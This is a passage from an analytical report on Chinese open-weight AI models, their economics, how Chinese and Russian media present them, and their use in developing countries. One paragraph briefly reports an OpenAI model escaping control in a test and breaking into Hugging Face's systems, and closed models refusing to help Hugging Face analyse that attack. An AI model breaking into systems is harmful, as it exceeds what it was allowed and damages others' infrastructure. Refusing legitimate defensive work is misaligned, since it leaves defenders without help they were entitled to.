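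In the same survey, however, open models' share of the tokens that businesses use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The average price of an open-model token therefore fell from a little over half the overall average to about a fifth of it. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Li Mingming that rising use after a price increase doesn't prove that a lab can set its own prices. Customers may leave once competition grows and chips are easier to get.

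On this evidence, the labs publish their model weights mainly for their own reasons, and state support lets some of them keep doing so for longer than their revenue would allow. Private instructions from the state could change that judgement, but outsiders would be unlikely to see them. Outsiders should learn more about DeepSeek's funding, because to list in Shanghai it will have to publish a prospectus that names its main shareholders and reports the government grants it has received.

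## How do Chinese and Russian-language media present the models?

Chinese business media have written at length about how little the labs earn, but state media hardly mention this when they cover open models. Xinhua has presented the models to readers abroad as help for poorer countries, while its domestic coverage has focused more on the American and European companies that build on them. Russian state media treat the models mainly as a defeat for the United States.

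The outlets have different incentives. Xinhua, People's Daily, Global Times and China Daily belong to the Chinese party-state. The translation site InoSMI and the multilingual news agency Sputnik belong to the Russian state group Rossiya Segodnya. Business outlets such as Yicai in Shanghai and Vedomosti in Moscow write for readers with money at stake, but a commercial outlet can still have an owner with an interest in the coverage. Yicai is part of a state-owned broadcasting group, and Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post. State media in both countries also translate foreign journalism, and their editors can shape a story by choosing which article to translate and writing a new headline.

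### Where the "intelligence gap" comes from

In the Chinese phrase 智能鸿沟, 智能 means "intelligence" as in "artificial intelligence", and 鸿沟 is an old word for a wide divide, also used in 数字鸿沟 ("digital divide"). "AI gap" would be a clearer translation than "intelligence gap", which an English reader could take to be about spies or IQ.

Chinese officials were using the phrase 智能鸿沟 by October 2023. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for cooperation with and aid to developing countries to bridge the 智能鸿沟, which the official English version translates as "the gap in AI". It is unclear who used the phrase first.

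By July 2026 journalists were using the idea of an "intelligence divide" in their own questions and reports. An interviewer for the overseas edition of People's Daily cited the 2023 initiative and a later official plan, then asked how far China's promised training places and AI centres could close the gap. Xinhua's *China Focus* article of 29 July uses the idea twice. Near the end, it gives "bridging the intelligence divide" as the official aim of WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, but its opening sentence says that the models themselves are "poised to bridge the global 'intelligence gap'".

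Xinhua's opening describes companies closing the gap by publishing weights, whereas the 2023 text called for governments to close it through cooperation and aid.

### What did Xinhua claim on 29 July?

Xinhua published the article in English two days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. The article cites good sources for several facts about the models but none for its main claim about their effect on the world.

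| Claim | Source Xinhua gives | What Xinhua leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The models will bridge the gap for "less developed nations and grassroots innovators" | None | The computing power, data and trained people that users need |
| Western companies' closed models create an oligopoly and widen a "governance gap" | None | American open-weight models, and ByteDance's closed ones |
| Developers everywhere may freely download, run and adapt K3 | Moonshot's WeChat account | The separate agreement that large companies need before selling access |
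| Moonshot raised computing efficiency by 250% | Moonshot's WeChat account | What it compared K3 with |
| K3 ranks third in the world and costs a third as much as Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis for the rank, none for the price | The cost of the machines needed to run K3 oneself |
| Chinese models had 41% of downloads in a year | Hugging Face | Automatic and repeat downloads, and lower estimates |
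| Chinese open models have had 10 billion downloads | People's Daily | How anyone counted them |
| Alibaba's models have more variants than Google's and Meta's combined | Hugging Face, through MIT Technology Review | How much work went into each variant |
| Countries in Southeast Asia "and beyond" are embracing the models | None | Malaysia's retraction of its announcement, and any country beyond the region |

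Xinhua's examples don't fit the opening sentence very well. The only countries it names as adopters are Singapore, one of the world's richest, and Malaysia, which is much richer than most developing countries. It describes no grassroots innovators, and the one person it quotes, Liu Tieyan, heads a research academy in Beijing.

The Italian technology site AI-Radar also reports Malaysia's announcement without the retraction. Its article *The "Open-Weight" Strategy Challenging Silicio Valley* describes Singapore's and Malaysia's choices in almost the same words as Xinhua and in the same order. The two outlets probably drew on the same earlier article, so Xinhua may have repeated an outdated fact without meaning to mislead, though it had the resources to check.

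### Chinese scholars who say the gap is widening

On the same day as Xinhua's article, a news site in Henan province reprinted the People's Daily interview, in which Chinese specialists were much less optimistic. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, said the 智能鸿沟 ("intelligence divide") covered computing power, data, talent and the ability to govern AI, and was still widening overall. She said open models make AI easier to use and adapt, but a country that has them will still struggle to keep innovating if it lacks computing infrastructure, data and skilled people. She called open source an important tool but "not the whole answer" to the divide.

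Cui Shoujun, a professor at Renmin University, described how the AI gap between countries reinforces itself. Computing power attracts talented people, who produce models. The models gather data, the data attract capital, and the capital pays for more computing power. Many developing countries take part only as users and suppliers of data. In negotiations over technical standards, he said, a country that has never trained a large model can't judge how a proposed standard would affect it and has to accept other people's definitions.

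Xiao also warned that countries without their own abilities would "passively accept other countries' technology and rules". She didn't say which other countries she meant, and her warning applies equally well to China, since some Chinese legal scholars like the idea that open models will carry Chinese rules abroad.

Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, is more hopeful. China Economic Net's *Open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (2026) reports an interview with him after the BRICS summit in September. Lin thinks open weights let poorer countries use advanced technology in industries that suit them, and that countries entering a new industry can adopt AI at once because they have no old equipment to replace. But he says each country needs "local talent" to do the work, and that the gap "will widen further" if the Global South misses the chance.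 The journalist, Zhao Xiaopeng, cites the World Bank and Microsoft for figures on the gap and describes the early uses as small.

A Global Times commentary of 4 August, by a BRICS specialist at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, says that the "AI gap" is growing fast and that open source will help to close it. It warns that developing countries that rely on foreign AI will lose part of their economic output to rich countries by paying for cloud computing, models, licences and imported equipment.

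The same commentary celebrates China's sales of many of the items on that list. It puts China's exports of AI and related products at more than $480 billion in the first half of 2026, and says China now exports a whole "system" of computing power, algorithms, standards and services. It doesn't address the fact that a country that downloads Qwen for free still sends money abroad if it then buys Chinese servers and rents a Chinese cloud. The commentary is still useful evidence, because a writer at a state think tank openly treats open models and commercial exports as parts of one effort.

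Chinese media don't take a single position on whether open models are closing the gap. Xinhua's account is the simplest and the most directly aimed at foreigners.

### What Xinhua tells Chinese readers

Xinhua's Chinese-language reports from San Francisco are about American companies. Its reporter's notes of 28 July, a day before the "intelligence gap" article, describe American firms turning to cheaper open models and cite the Associated Press, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. They also retell an incident that Nvidia had described, in which an OpenAI model got out of control in an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and was able to respond.

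A longer survey by the same reporter on 27 August is full of technical detail:

- Harvey, an American legal AI company, trained its Tenet model from Kimi K3 in about two months, using some 1,750 simulated legal tasks and settings. Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many of the broad legal tasks as the original K3.
- The company behind the Cursor programming tool built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5.
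- Cognition, in the United States, and Cosine, in Britain, built their software-engineering products on Kimi models.
- Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, largely followed DeepSeek V3's design for its own open model. It also used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training examples.

Much of this comes from the companies' own technical reports, so it is far easier to check than the claim about poorer countries. The reporter concludes that China's influence is expanding from selling products abroad to exporting technology. Neither article mentions developing countries. People's Daily Online reprinted the August survey the next day, so both of the party-state's main news organisations carried it.

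A Xinhua report from Lisbon in November mostly concerns European business and mentions developing countries only briefly. The British financial company Revolut had replaced its OpenAI and Anthropic coding assistants with Z.ai's GLM, which became the default for about 2,000 engineers. Revolut's head of AI infrastructure told Xinhua that average coding time had fallen by about 60% and AI costs by nearly 90%. Li Dahai, chief executive of the Chinese developer ModelBest, made the case for developing countries. He said that his company was training a national model for Laos with Chinese partners, but the report quotes nobody from Laos.

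In these articles, Xinhua consistently names engineers and technical documents when it writes about rich companies, but its coverage of poor countries is weaker, relying on general claims or a Chinese supplier. The articles are too few to establish an editorial policy.

### The same ranking in state and business media

Chinese outlets report weekly on OpenRouter, a marketplace whose token counts favour cheap models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in September that Chinese models had processed 61.2 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models. Its first sentence says the Chinese models led "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities".

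State media make such figures sound more important. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a Global Times report, gives 86.74 trillion tokens against 18.97 trillion and describes the token as "a key measure of AI usage". The August commentary presents Chinese models' share of OpenRouter as two thirds of the world market. The headline of China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) also treats OpenRouter's figures as global, though OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use.

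Yicai also reports unfavorable news about the models. In November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a thirtieth week in the lead but noted that the Chinese models' volume had fallen by 6.7% while the site's total had risen by 8.2%. Yicai's keywords for the article include "Monetization Remains Weak". Investors considering shares in Z.ai or MiniMax need this information, which gives Yicai, a state-owned business outlet, a good reason to publish it.

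### How a Chinese figure returns as foreign opinion

In November, the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reported that Chinese open AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. Its article, *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026), credits the figure to China's state broadcaster CGTN in the headline. People's Daily put the figure in the headline of its Chinese article of 21 November but left it out of the headline of a similar English article six days later, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

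The figure of 10 billion downloads also returned to China through Kenyan media. On 10 October, the website of People's Daily's overseas edition ran an item in its "foreign media say" series about a Kenya Broadcasting Corporation article that praised Chinese models as a way out of technological dependence for Africa and repeated the figure. The Chinese item names neither the article's author nor the source of the number. A Chinese reader could easily take it for independent African confirmation of a figure that China's industry ministry had released in July.

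Global Times handled an American article much more carefully. Its abridged translation of a New York Times report on Chinese AI in Africa changes the headline to "When Africans meet China's large AI models", omitting the original's mention of worry in Silicon Valley. But the translation gives the original title in its first line and keeps facts that complicate a simple success story. Many African developers still pay for American models, especially for programming, and most of the money in Kenya's AI sector goes to American companies.

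### InoSMI and the "gift to all mankind"

On 11 October InoSMI published a translation of a South China Morning Post article about Epoch AI's study of the labs' revenue. The translation ran under the headline "A gift to all mankind: China has broken the greedy US monopoly once and for all".

The translated article begins by saying that Chinese labs face hard competition from the companies that host their models and find it very difficult to turn popularity into steady income. It then explains where the money goes and how the labs are trying to get more of it, which makes it hard to see the models as a gift. The article doesn't describe American companies as greedy or claim that China has broken a monopoly, and it concludes that it is too early to judge the new payment arrangements.

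InoSMI also gave the page a more accurate title, which appears in the browser tab: "Chinese open-weight AI models are attracting more and more users. Who is making money from them?" This is presumably close to the newspaper's own headline. InoSMI chose the "gift" version for social media previews of the link.

The summary under the headline is worse, because it attributes the exaggeration to the South China Morning Post. It cites the newspaper for the claim that Chinese companies have made a "noble breakthrough" while American corporations hide their work behind expensive subscriptions. A Russian who reads only the headline and the summary will believe that a Hong Kong newspaper praised the labs for their generosity. The newspaper's reporter actually wrote about how the labs lose business, even though its owner, Alibaba, would have had every reason to welcome such praise.

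InoSMI treated other articles similarly. On 17 July it published *Россия, Китай и еще почти 30 стран представили прорывную инициативу по ИИ* (ИноСМИ, 2026), translated from the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, and a translation of Xinhua's report on Xi's speech in Shanghai. On 23 September it published a Foreign Policy article by Lizzi C. Lee.

| Original publisher | Title in the page's code | Headline that readers see |
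|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | President Xi Jinping gave a speech at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference | China has found an answer to the challenges of the age: Xi announced changes in AI |
| Berliner Zeitung | China is creating an AI alliance with countries of the Global South | Russia, China and almost 30 more countries presented a breakthrough AI initiative |
| Foreign Policy | This is the reason for Chinese AI's success in the Global South | Beijing has won the AI race. Here is how Chinese models surpass American ones |
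| South China Morning Post | Chinese open-weight AI models are attracting more and more users. Who is making money from them? | A gift to all mankind: China has broken the greedy US monopoly once and for all |

Foreign Policy's article was distorted less than the South China Morning Post's, since Lee does think Chinese models are doing well. She compares them to Linux, the free operating system on which companies built profitable businesses, and to the Chinese batteries and motors that African firms assemble into electric motorcycles. But she doesn't say that China has won a race against America. She also argues that Chinese AI doesn't need backing from the central government and that Beijing is following the lead of developers around the world, whereas InoSMI's headline gives Beijing the credit.

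InoSMI dropped developing countries from two of these headlines, replacing them with a victory over the United States in one and Russia's own role in the other. It gave even Xinhua's plain report a warmer headline, so the changes look more like the site's usual way of attracting readers than special treatment for critical articles. Four pages are too few to tell how regular the practice is.

### What do other Russian outlets add?

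The Russian newspapers outside the state groups wrote more about power and less about generosity. Summarising its 19 July article on the kind of AI China was "serving" to the world, Vedomosti said the open-source policy was helping the country gain a foothold in the Global South. On the same day, Vladimir Ovchinsky wrote in Zavtra, a nationalist weekly, that China was building a "new global order" in AI and challenging American dominance. He called Xi's speech a clear attempt to lead the writing of global rules and described WAICO's members as friendly to China. Many analysts in Washington would agree with all of these points but would be less pleased about them.

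Sputnik's Chinese service, a Russian state outlet for Chinese readers, uses mostly Chinese material. Sputnik's (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) *Kimi K3模型跻身全球前列，中国以“开源”重塑全球AI竞争格局* (2026), published on 20 July, carries an interview with a professor at a university in southern China, quotes Xi's speech and the government's action plan at length, and repeats the figure of 10 billion downloads without a source. It also quotes praise from Americans, including Elon Musk's one-word comment, "Impressive". The small Russian contribution is a mid-article link to a report that "Russia, China and more than 25 countries" had founded WAICO. The report names Russia first, as InoSMI's headline does.

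Sputnik gives the increase in K3's efficiency over the previous model as "about 2.5倍". In everyday Chinese, that can mean efficiency rose to either 2.5 or 3.5 times the old level. Xinhua's "by 250 percent" means the larger figure.

A month later Sputnik reported that Chinese open models had overtaken closed ones on an American platform for the first time, citing the South China Morning Post. But the figure in the article, 62% on 22 August, covers all open models on the platform, including non-Chinese ones. It also seems to conflict with Sputnik's July report that open models had already reached 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in June. The August figure may cover a day and the June figure a month, but Sputnik doesn't explain the difference.

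### Does any of this show coordination?

Chinese state media routinely coordinate with each other. Xinhua and People's Daily answer to the same leadership and reprint each other's work. Coordination between Chinese and Russian outlets would be more surprising, and these articles don't show it.

The similarities have simpler explanations than a common script. InoSMI labels its Xinhua translation as Xinhua's. Sputnik printed the figure of 10 billion downloads on the day a Chinese ministry official used it in public. Both countries' governments dislike American dominance in technology, so their journalists don't need instructions to welcome a strong Chinese rival. The differences are also evidence against a common script. Chinese editors use several names for the gap, and InoSMI removed the Global South from headlines where Beijing would presumably have liked to keep it.

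Stronger evidence of coordination would be identical unattributed passages in both countries' media, a leaked instruction, or a claim that appeared in Russia before any Chinese source published it. The news organisations could have private arrangements that leave no such evidence.

### Do readers believe it?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how readers respond to this coverage. Kenyan and Ukrainian editors have printed Chinese figures, but publication alone doesn't show how many people read them or whether they changed readers' views of China.

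The evidence about developers is better, and they seem to judge the models by trying them. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical one about affordability, access and agency. In the New York Times article that Global Times translated, a Ugandan developer said he had tested American and Chinese tools on his country's languages before choosing Alibaba's. Others compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using an American one to renting. Chinese state media say something similar about technological independence, but these developers had their own reasons for saying it, because the Chinese models cost less and could be modified.

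## What do developing countries and independent developers gain?

The benefit of a free model to a user depends first on whether their machine's chips have enough memory to hold the model's weights. The total size of the weights therefore determines the minimum hardware they need.

### What it takes to run a model

Developers can store a model's weights at different levels of precision. Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation page for the model, the company prepared K3 for 4-bit precision during the later stages of training and published it in that form. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip for AI work), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would barely hold the 4-bit weights.

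The files that Moonshot published are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes by Willison's count. The 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every small block of weights, and some parts of the model presumably use more bits. Loading the files takes twelve H200s. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight, so a buyer would need two servers.

The chips' memory must also hold the text the model is working on. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or eight AMD MI355Xs, and notes that K3 barely fits on one eight-chip B300 server. With the slightly older B200, a user needs at least sixteen chips. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, advises using several machines for real traffic.

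| Model | Size of the weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | A computer with about 32 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB (published files) | A server with eight B300 or MI355X chips |

A student in Kampala with a good laptop can run either of the first two offline for free. A server that can run K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than most small firms and many public bodies can afford.

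They could rent the chips instead. In July, Hyperstack, which rents out chips, got K3 running on 32 of Nvidia's older H100s, which isn't one of vLLM's recommended configurations. The model took eleven minutes to start and cost $64 an hour to run, which would come to $46,080 for 30 days non-stop.

### Paying for tokens instead of machines

The third option is to buy tokens from a hosting provider. Most providers sold K3 at launch for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $0.50 for the much smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.

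Suppose a small firm sends a model 100 million tokens of documents a month and gets 20 million tokens of answers.

| Option | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, at Z.ai's announced price | $25 |
| Kimi K3, from a hosting provider | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5, at about three times K3's price | $1,800 |
| Kimi K3, on 32 rented H100s | $46,080 |

Renting the chips would be cheaper than buying tokens only if the firm had about 77 times as much work and the 32 chips could handle it all. A firm with less work might still rent them if its documents were too sensitive to send to a hosting provider. Most small firms will do better running a small model on their own machine or paying by the token for a large one.

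Chinese labs don't deserve all the credit for low AI prices, which had already fallen steeply before DeepSeek released R1. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that the price of processing a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. But the World Bank also argues that open models push sellers of closed models to keep prices low or offer something better. If so, a developer in Lagos may pay less because of Chinese models even without using them.

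### What small firms have built

The best-known African example is JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its founders, Sentai Simons and Daniele Pisani, adapted a Chinese open model using about a million legal files. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) puts the cost of development and maintenance at roughly $25,000. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and told Xinhua that they would not have a business without the savings.

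Simons's estimate comes to more than a dollar a file. Claude Fable 5 costs roughly $9 per million input tokens, three times K3's price, so a dollar pays for it to read about 110,000 tokens, the length of a book. Few legal records are that long. The estimate could still be right if the system reads each file many times or if Simons included years of customers' searches. But he could also have used a cheaper American model. He probably saved a lot of money, though a fortyfold saving looks too high.

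The finished system takes up about 140 gigabytes, according to Science and Technology Daily's (科技日报) *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. That is less than a tenth of K3's size and small enough to fit on a single server.

Other firms mix suppliers. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims and looks for fraud, uses Z.ai's GLM models alongside Western ones. For high-volume work such as extracting data, sorting documents and answering customers, it found that the Chinese models gave comparable results and were cheaper.

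In Kenya, a shortage of computing power is a problem as well as money. Michael Michie, who runs EverseTech, a start-up that provides local AI hardware and builds applications for businesses, told Xinhua (*Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization*, 2026) that most of his clients choose Chinese models because the country has few AI accelerator chips and these models need less computation. He also thinks they perform as well as American models, "sometimes even better".

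Xinhua has little reason to report on a firm that tried Qwen and gave up, so these cases don't show how often such projects succeed. The developers in them wanted the same things: a low price, modest hardware needs and the freedom to train the model on their own data.

Independent programmers can also improve the models. Moonshot published its code for one of K3's main calculations, and vLLM's developers built it into their program. Shikhar Mishra, an independent contributor, then rewrote it to run faster on the H100, an older chip that more people can get. vLLM's developers checked his changes on newer hardware within a day and used them to improve their own version.

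Another speedup by outsiders came from the company Inferact, which trained a small helper model that predicts the next several tokens. K3 then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. On 16 Nvidia chips, the speed for a single user rose from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Inferact published the helper model, so anyone who runs K3 can use it. Outsiders could not have made either improvement to a closed model.

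### Do the models speak local languages?

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have much less text online. Models therefore perform worse in these languages, and they usually split the words into more tokens, which makes the same message cost more to process. A cheap model helps offset this cost, and open weights let developers train the model further on text in these languages.

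In Uganda, Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google research scientist, tested American and Chinese models before building Sunflower, which gives farmers weather reports and farming advice in their own languages. To his surprise, Alibaba's Qwen handled dozens of Ugandan languages better than models from Meta and Google. It was also cheaper and easier to adapt with his own data. Sunflower now supports more than 30 languages.

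Xinhua's account ends there, but Munga adds that Sunflower's developer used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. The developer chose Qwen for the first project because of its advantage in Ugandan languages, but that advantage wasn't enough to keep Qwen for the next one.

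None of these accounts gives test scores, so it is hard to say how large Qwen's advantage was. That advantage may not carry over to Hausa, Amharic or other languages outside Uganda, since a model's performance in a language depends on how much text in that language it was trained on.

#### Singapore's regional model

The evidence for South-East Asia is better because AI Singapore, a government research programme, has worked on the problem for several years. It develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages. It trained the first versions from scratch and based later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

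Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, and AI Singapore trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens from South-East Asian languages. At 4 bits per weight, the resulting model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. On release, it ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for the region's languages.

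AI Singapore helped create those tests, which is a reason for some caution. The score shows that Qwen was a good enough base for a specialised team to build a strong regional model on. But it reflects AI Singapore's training as well as Alibaba's, so it doesn't mean that an unmodified Qwen speaks good Burmese.

Singapore was rich enough to have paid for American models. Its poorer neighbours may gain more, because a developer in Jakarta or Phnom Penh can download SEA-LION for free and build on AI Singapore's work. Singapore also kept a version of SEA-LION built on Google's Gemma, so it has both an American and a Chinese supplier.

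### Why do governments choose these models?

The choice of a model can become tied to the choice of chips, as it did in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips in a national-scale AI service, with 3,000 of the chips by 2026. The next day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then said that the project belonged to a private company, Skyvast, and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in the country.

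Six days before Teo's announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Malaysia had a lot to lose. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main recipients of foreign investment in data centres, and North American firms announced more of that investment in East Asia and the Pacific than the region's own firms did. American pressure is a plausible reason for the retraction, but Malaysia never confirmed that this was the reason.

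The retraction was about chips, so a company or ministry in Malaysia could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on Nvidia hardware. Xinhua was therefore partly right to call Malaysia an adopter, but the national project that made the news did not go ahead as Teo had described it.

*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) identifies three attractions of the models for governments: price, the right to modify them, and "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own data and systems. A health ministry could, for example, train its own copy of a model on local diseases without sending patients' records abroad.

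Countries that distrust both China and the United States also have reason to use technology from each. John Tanui, the senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, says African countries want to use the best of what the two offer instead of choosing one of them. Kenya already does this. Huawei built the data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi, with a Chinese loan, and the centre now provides computing for the government, while Kenyan developers pay American companies for many of their tools. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, an article from Georgetown University, describes a similar mix in farming, where African governments have drawn on American start-ups and technical ideas and on Chinese infrastructure, training and applied research.

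Convenience also matters. Ahmet Acar, a former senior adviser at Amazon's cloud business, told the New York Times that developers wait a long time for approval to join some American AI companies' programmes and that Chinese firms make it easier to get support.

Some governments want a finished service more than a model. In July the China Meteorological Administration delivered an upgraded version of Mazu, its weather-warning system, to Djibouti. The system now forecasts on a 3-kilometre grid instead of a 9-kilometre one and updates its three-day forecast every six hours. For a small country with few meteorologists, such a service may be more useful than the weights of K3, even if it means relying on a supplier.

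### What else could they use?

A country that wants an open model has many suppliers. Besides the Chinese labs and the US companies Google, Meta and OpenAI, the World Bank lists France's Mistral, Switzerland's SwissAI, the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, India's Sarvam, South Africa's Lelapa AI and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. SwissAI also publishes its training data, which the Chinese labs don't. The Chilean centre leads the development of Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America based on Meta's Llama.

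American companies have also put more work into African languages than their share of downloads might suggest. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Google worked with African universities and research institutions on WAXAL, an open speech dataset, and that Meta's translation project now supports more than 50 African languages. Developers can use WAXAL to train any model, including Qwen, so Google's work may improve Chinese models.

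The United States lacks a large open model that matches the best Chinese ones, but Google's Gemma is a serious competitor among small models, as Sunflower shows. Google's open models have about 83,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a little over half of Qwen's total.

The Trump administration's main offer, by contrast, is the whole American stack, from chips to applications, which its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting to partner countries. Washington also leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. The American offer may appeal to a government that wants data centres, but it does little for a developer in Kampala who needs a small model that works offline. Munga argues that such developers are "choosing what China offers" and would switch if American companies offered something competitive.

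Daniels and Dohmen want Washington to compete more directly by supporting American open models, encouraging companies to use permissive licences and adjusting export controls. This would give developing countries a better alternative to Qwen, which would benefit them even if they didn't switch. The opportunity may not last, however, because the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, even as the total number of open models has grown.

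### The limits that free weights don't remove

A free model saves a country the cost of training its own, which only a few companies can afford. The country still needs electricity, internet access, computers and skilled people to use it.

High-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil had 18%, lower-middle-income countries such as India and Kenya had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

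Africa has about 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to an official at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* gives this as 1% of world capacity, but it is 0.4% of the 122 gigawatts the newspaper reports for the world. These totals cover all data centres, only some of which have the chips that large AI models need.

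Investment is growing but remains concentrated. Aykut and colleagues find that spending on data-centre projects in emerging and developing economies rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of $31 billion in 2024. They put it at more than $25 billion in 2026. Five American companies expect to invest more than $750 billion this year, about thirty times as much. The two totals cover slightly different things, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

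Between 2016 and September 2025, companies announced nearly $800 billion of data-centre investments outside their own countries. Africa attracted about $33 billion of this, or roughly 4%. North American firms accounted for $13 billion of Africa's share, African firms for $8 billion, and firms from East Asia and the Pacific, including China, for $4 billion. So although African developers like Chinese models, North American companies have announced more investment than Chinese companies in the data centres that might run them. Aykut and colleagues warn that some of these projects may be delayed or never open.

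The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, and can adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions. The model sizes in the table above support his view. For example, an app that identifies a crop disease from a photograph can run mostly on a phone.

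But even small AI needs basic services. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity, and more than two thirds have no dependable internet connection. An offline model can run without the internet, but someone must first download it and charge the device.

Some middle-income countries have a fair supply of AI skills. AI activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones, and India has more than any rich country in the World Bank's sample except the United States. Countries like these are in the best position to use open weights, because they have people who can adapt a model but often can't afford the best closed one.

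### Who is using AI, and whose?

Microsoft produces the best country-by-country estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymous usage data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The method allows comparisons between many countries, but in countries where few people use Microsoft's products, the results depend heavily on the adjustments. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it has an interest in the subject.

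Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. According to iAfrica, the share was about 15% in Namibia, Botswana and Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, and only 8.7% in Kenya, however enthusiastic Nairobi's start-ups may be about Qwen. It was below 8% in Uganda, the home of Sunflower.

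Microsoft's estimates for DeepSeek are older, from the second half of 2025. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) lists DeepSeek's market share as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. Capacity's *Microsoft report warns of DeepSeek's rise and a global AI divide* reports that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

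Openness explains only part of DeepSeek's popularity. American companies restrict their services in Belarus and Cuba, so people there have less choice. In many countries, DeepSeek's popularity also coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. People who use the default chatbot rely on DeepSeek's servers, so they gain nothing from the right to download the weights, except perhaps a lower price.

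Many people in developing countries use ChatGPT, a closed American service. In mid-2025 more than 40% of its traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. For someone who wants help with homework or a job application, a free closed chatbot serves much the same purpose as an open model and needs no setup. Open weights matter more to firms, universities and ministries that build services for other people.

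Xinhua's promise that open models will bridge the gap has not come true so far, at least in Microsoft's data. The gap between North and South was 12.1 percentage points in early 2026 and had widened since the previous half-year, while Chinese open models were spreading fast. It might have widened further without them, and services like Sunflower need time to reach people. Even then, farmers who get Sunflower's advice by text message or phone call may never appear in Microsoft's figures, even if they benefit.

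## Can adoption be turned into leverage?

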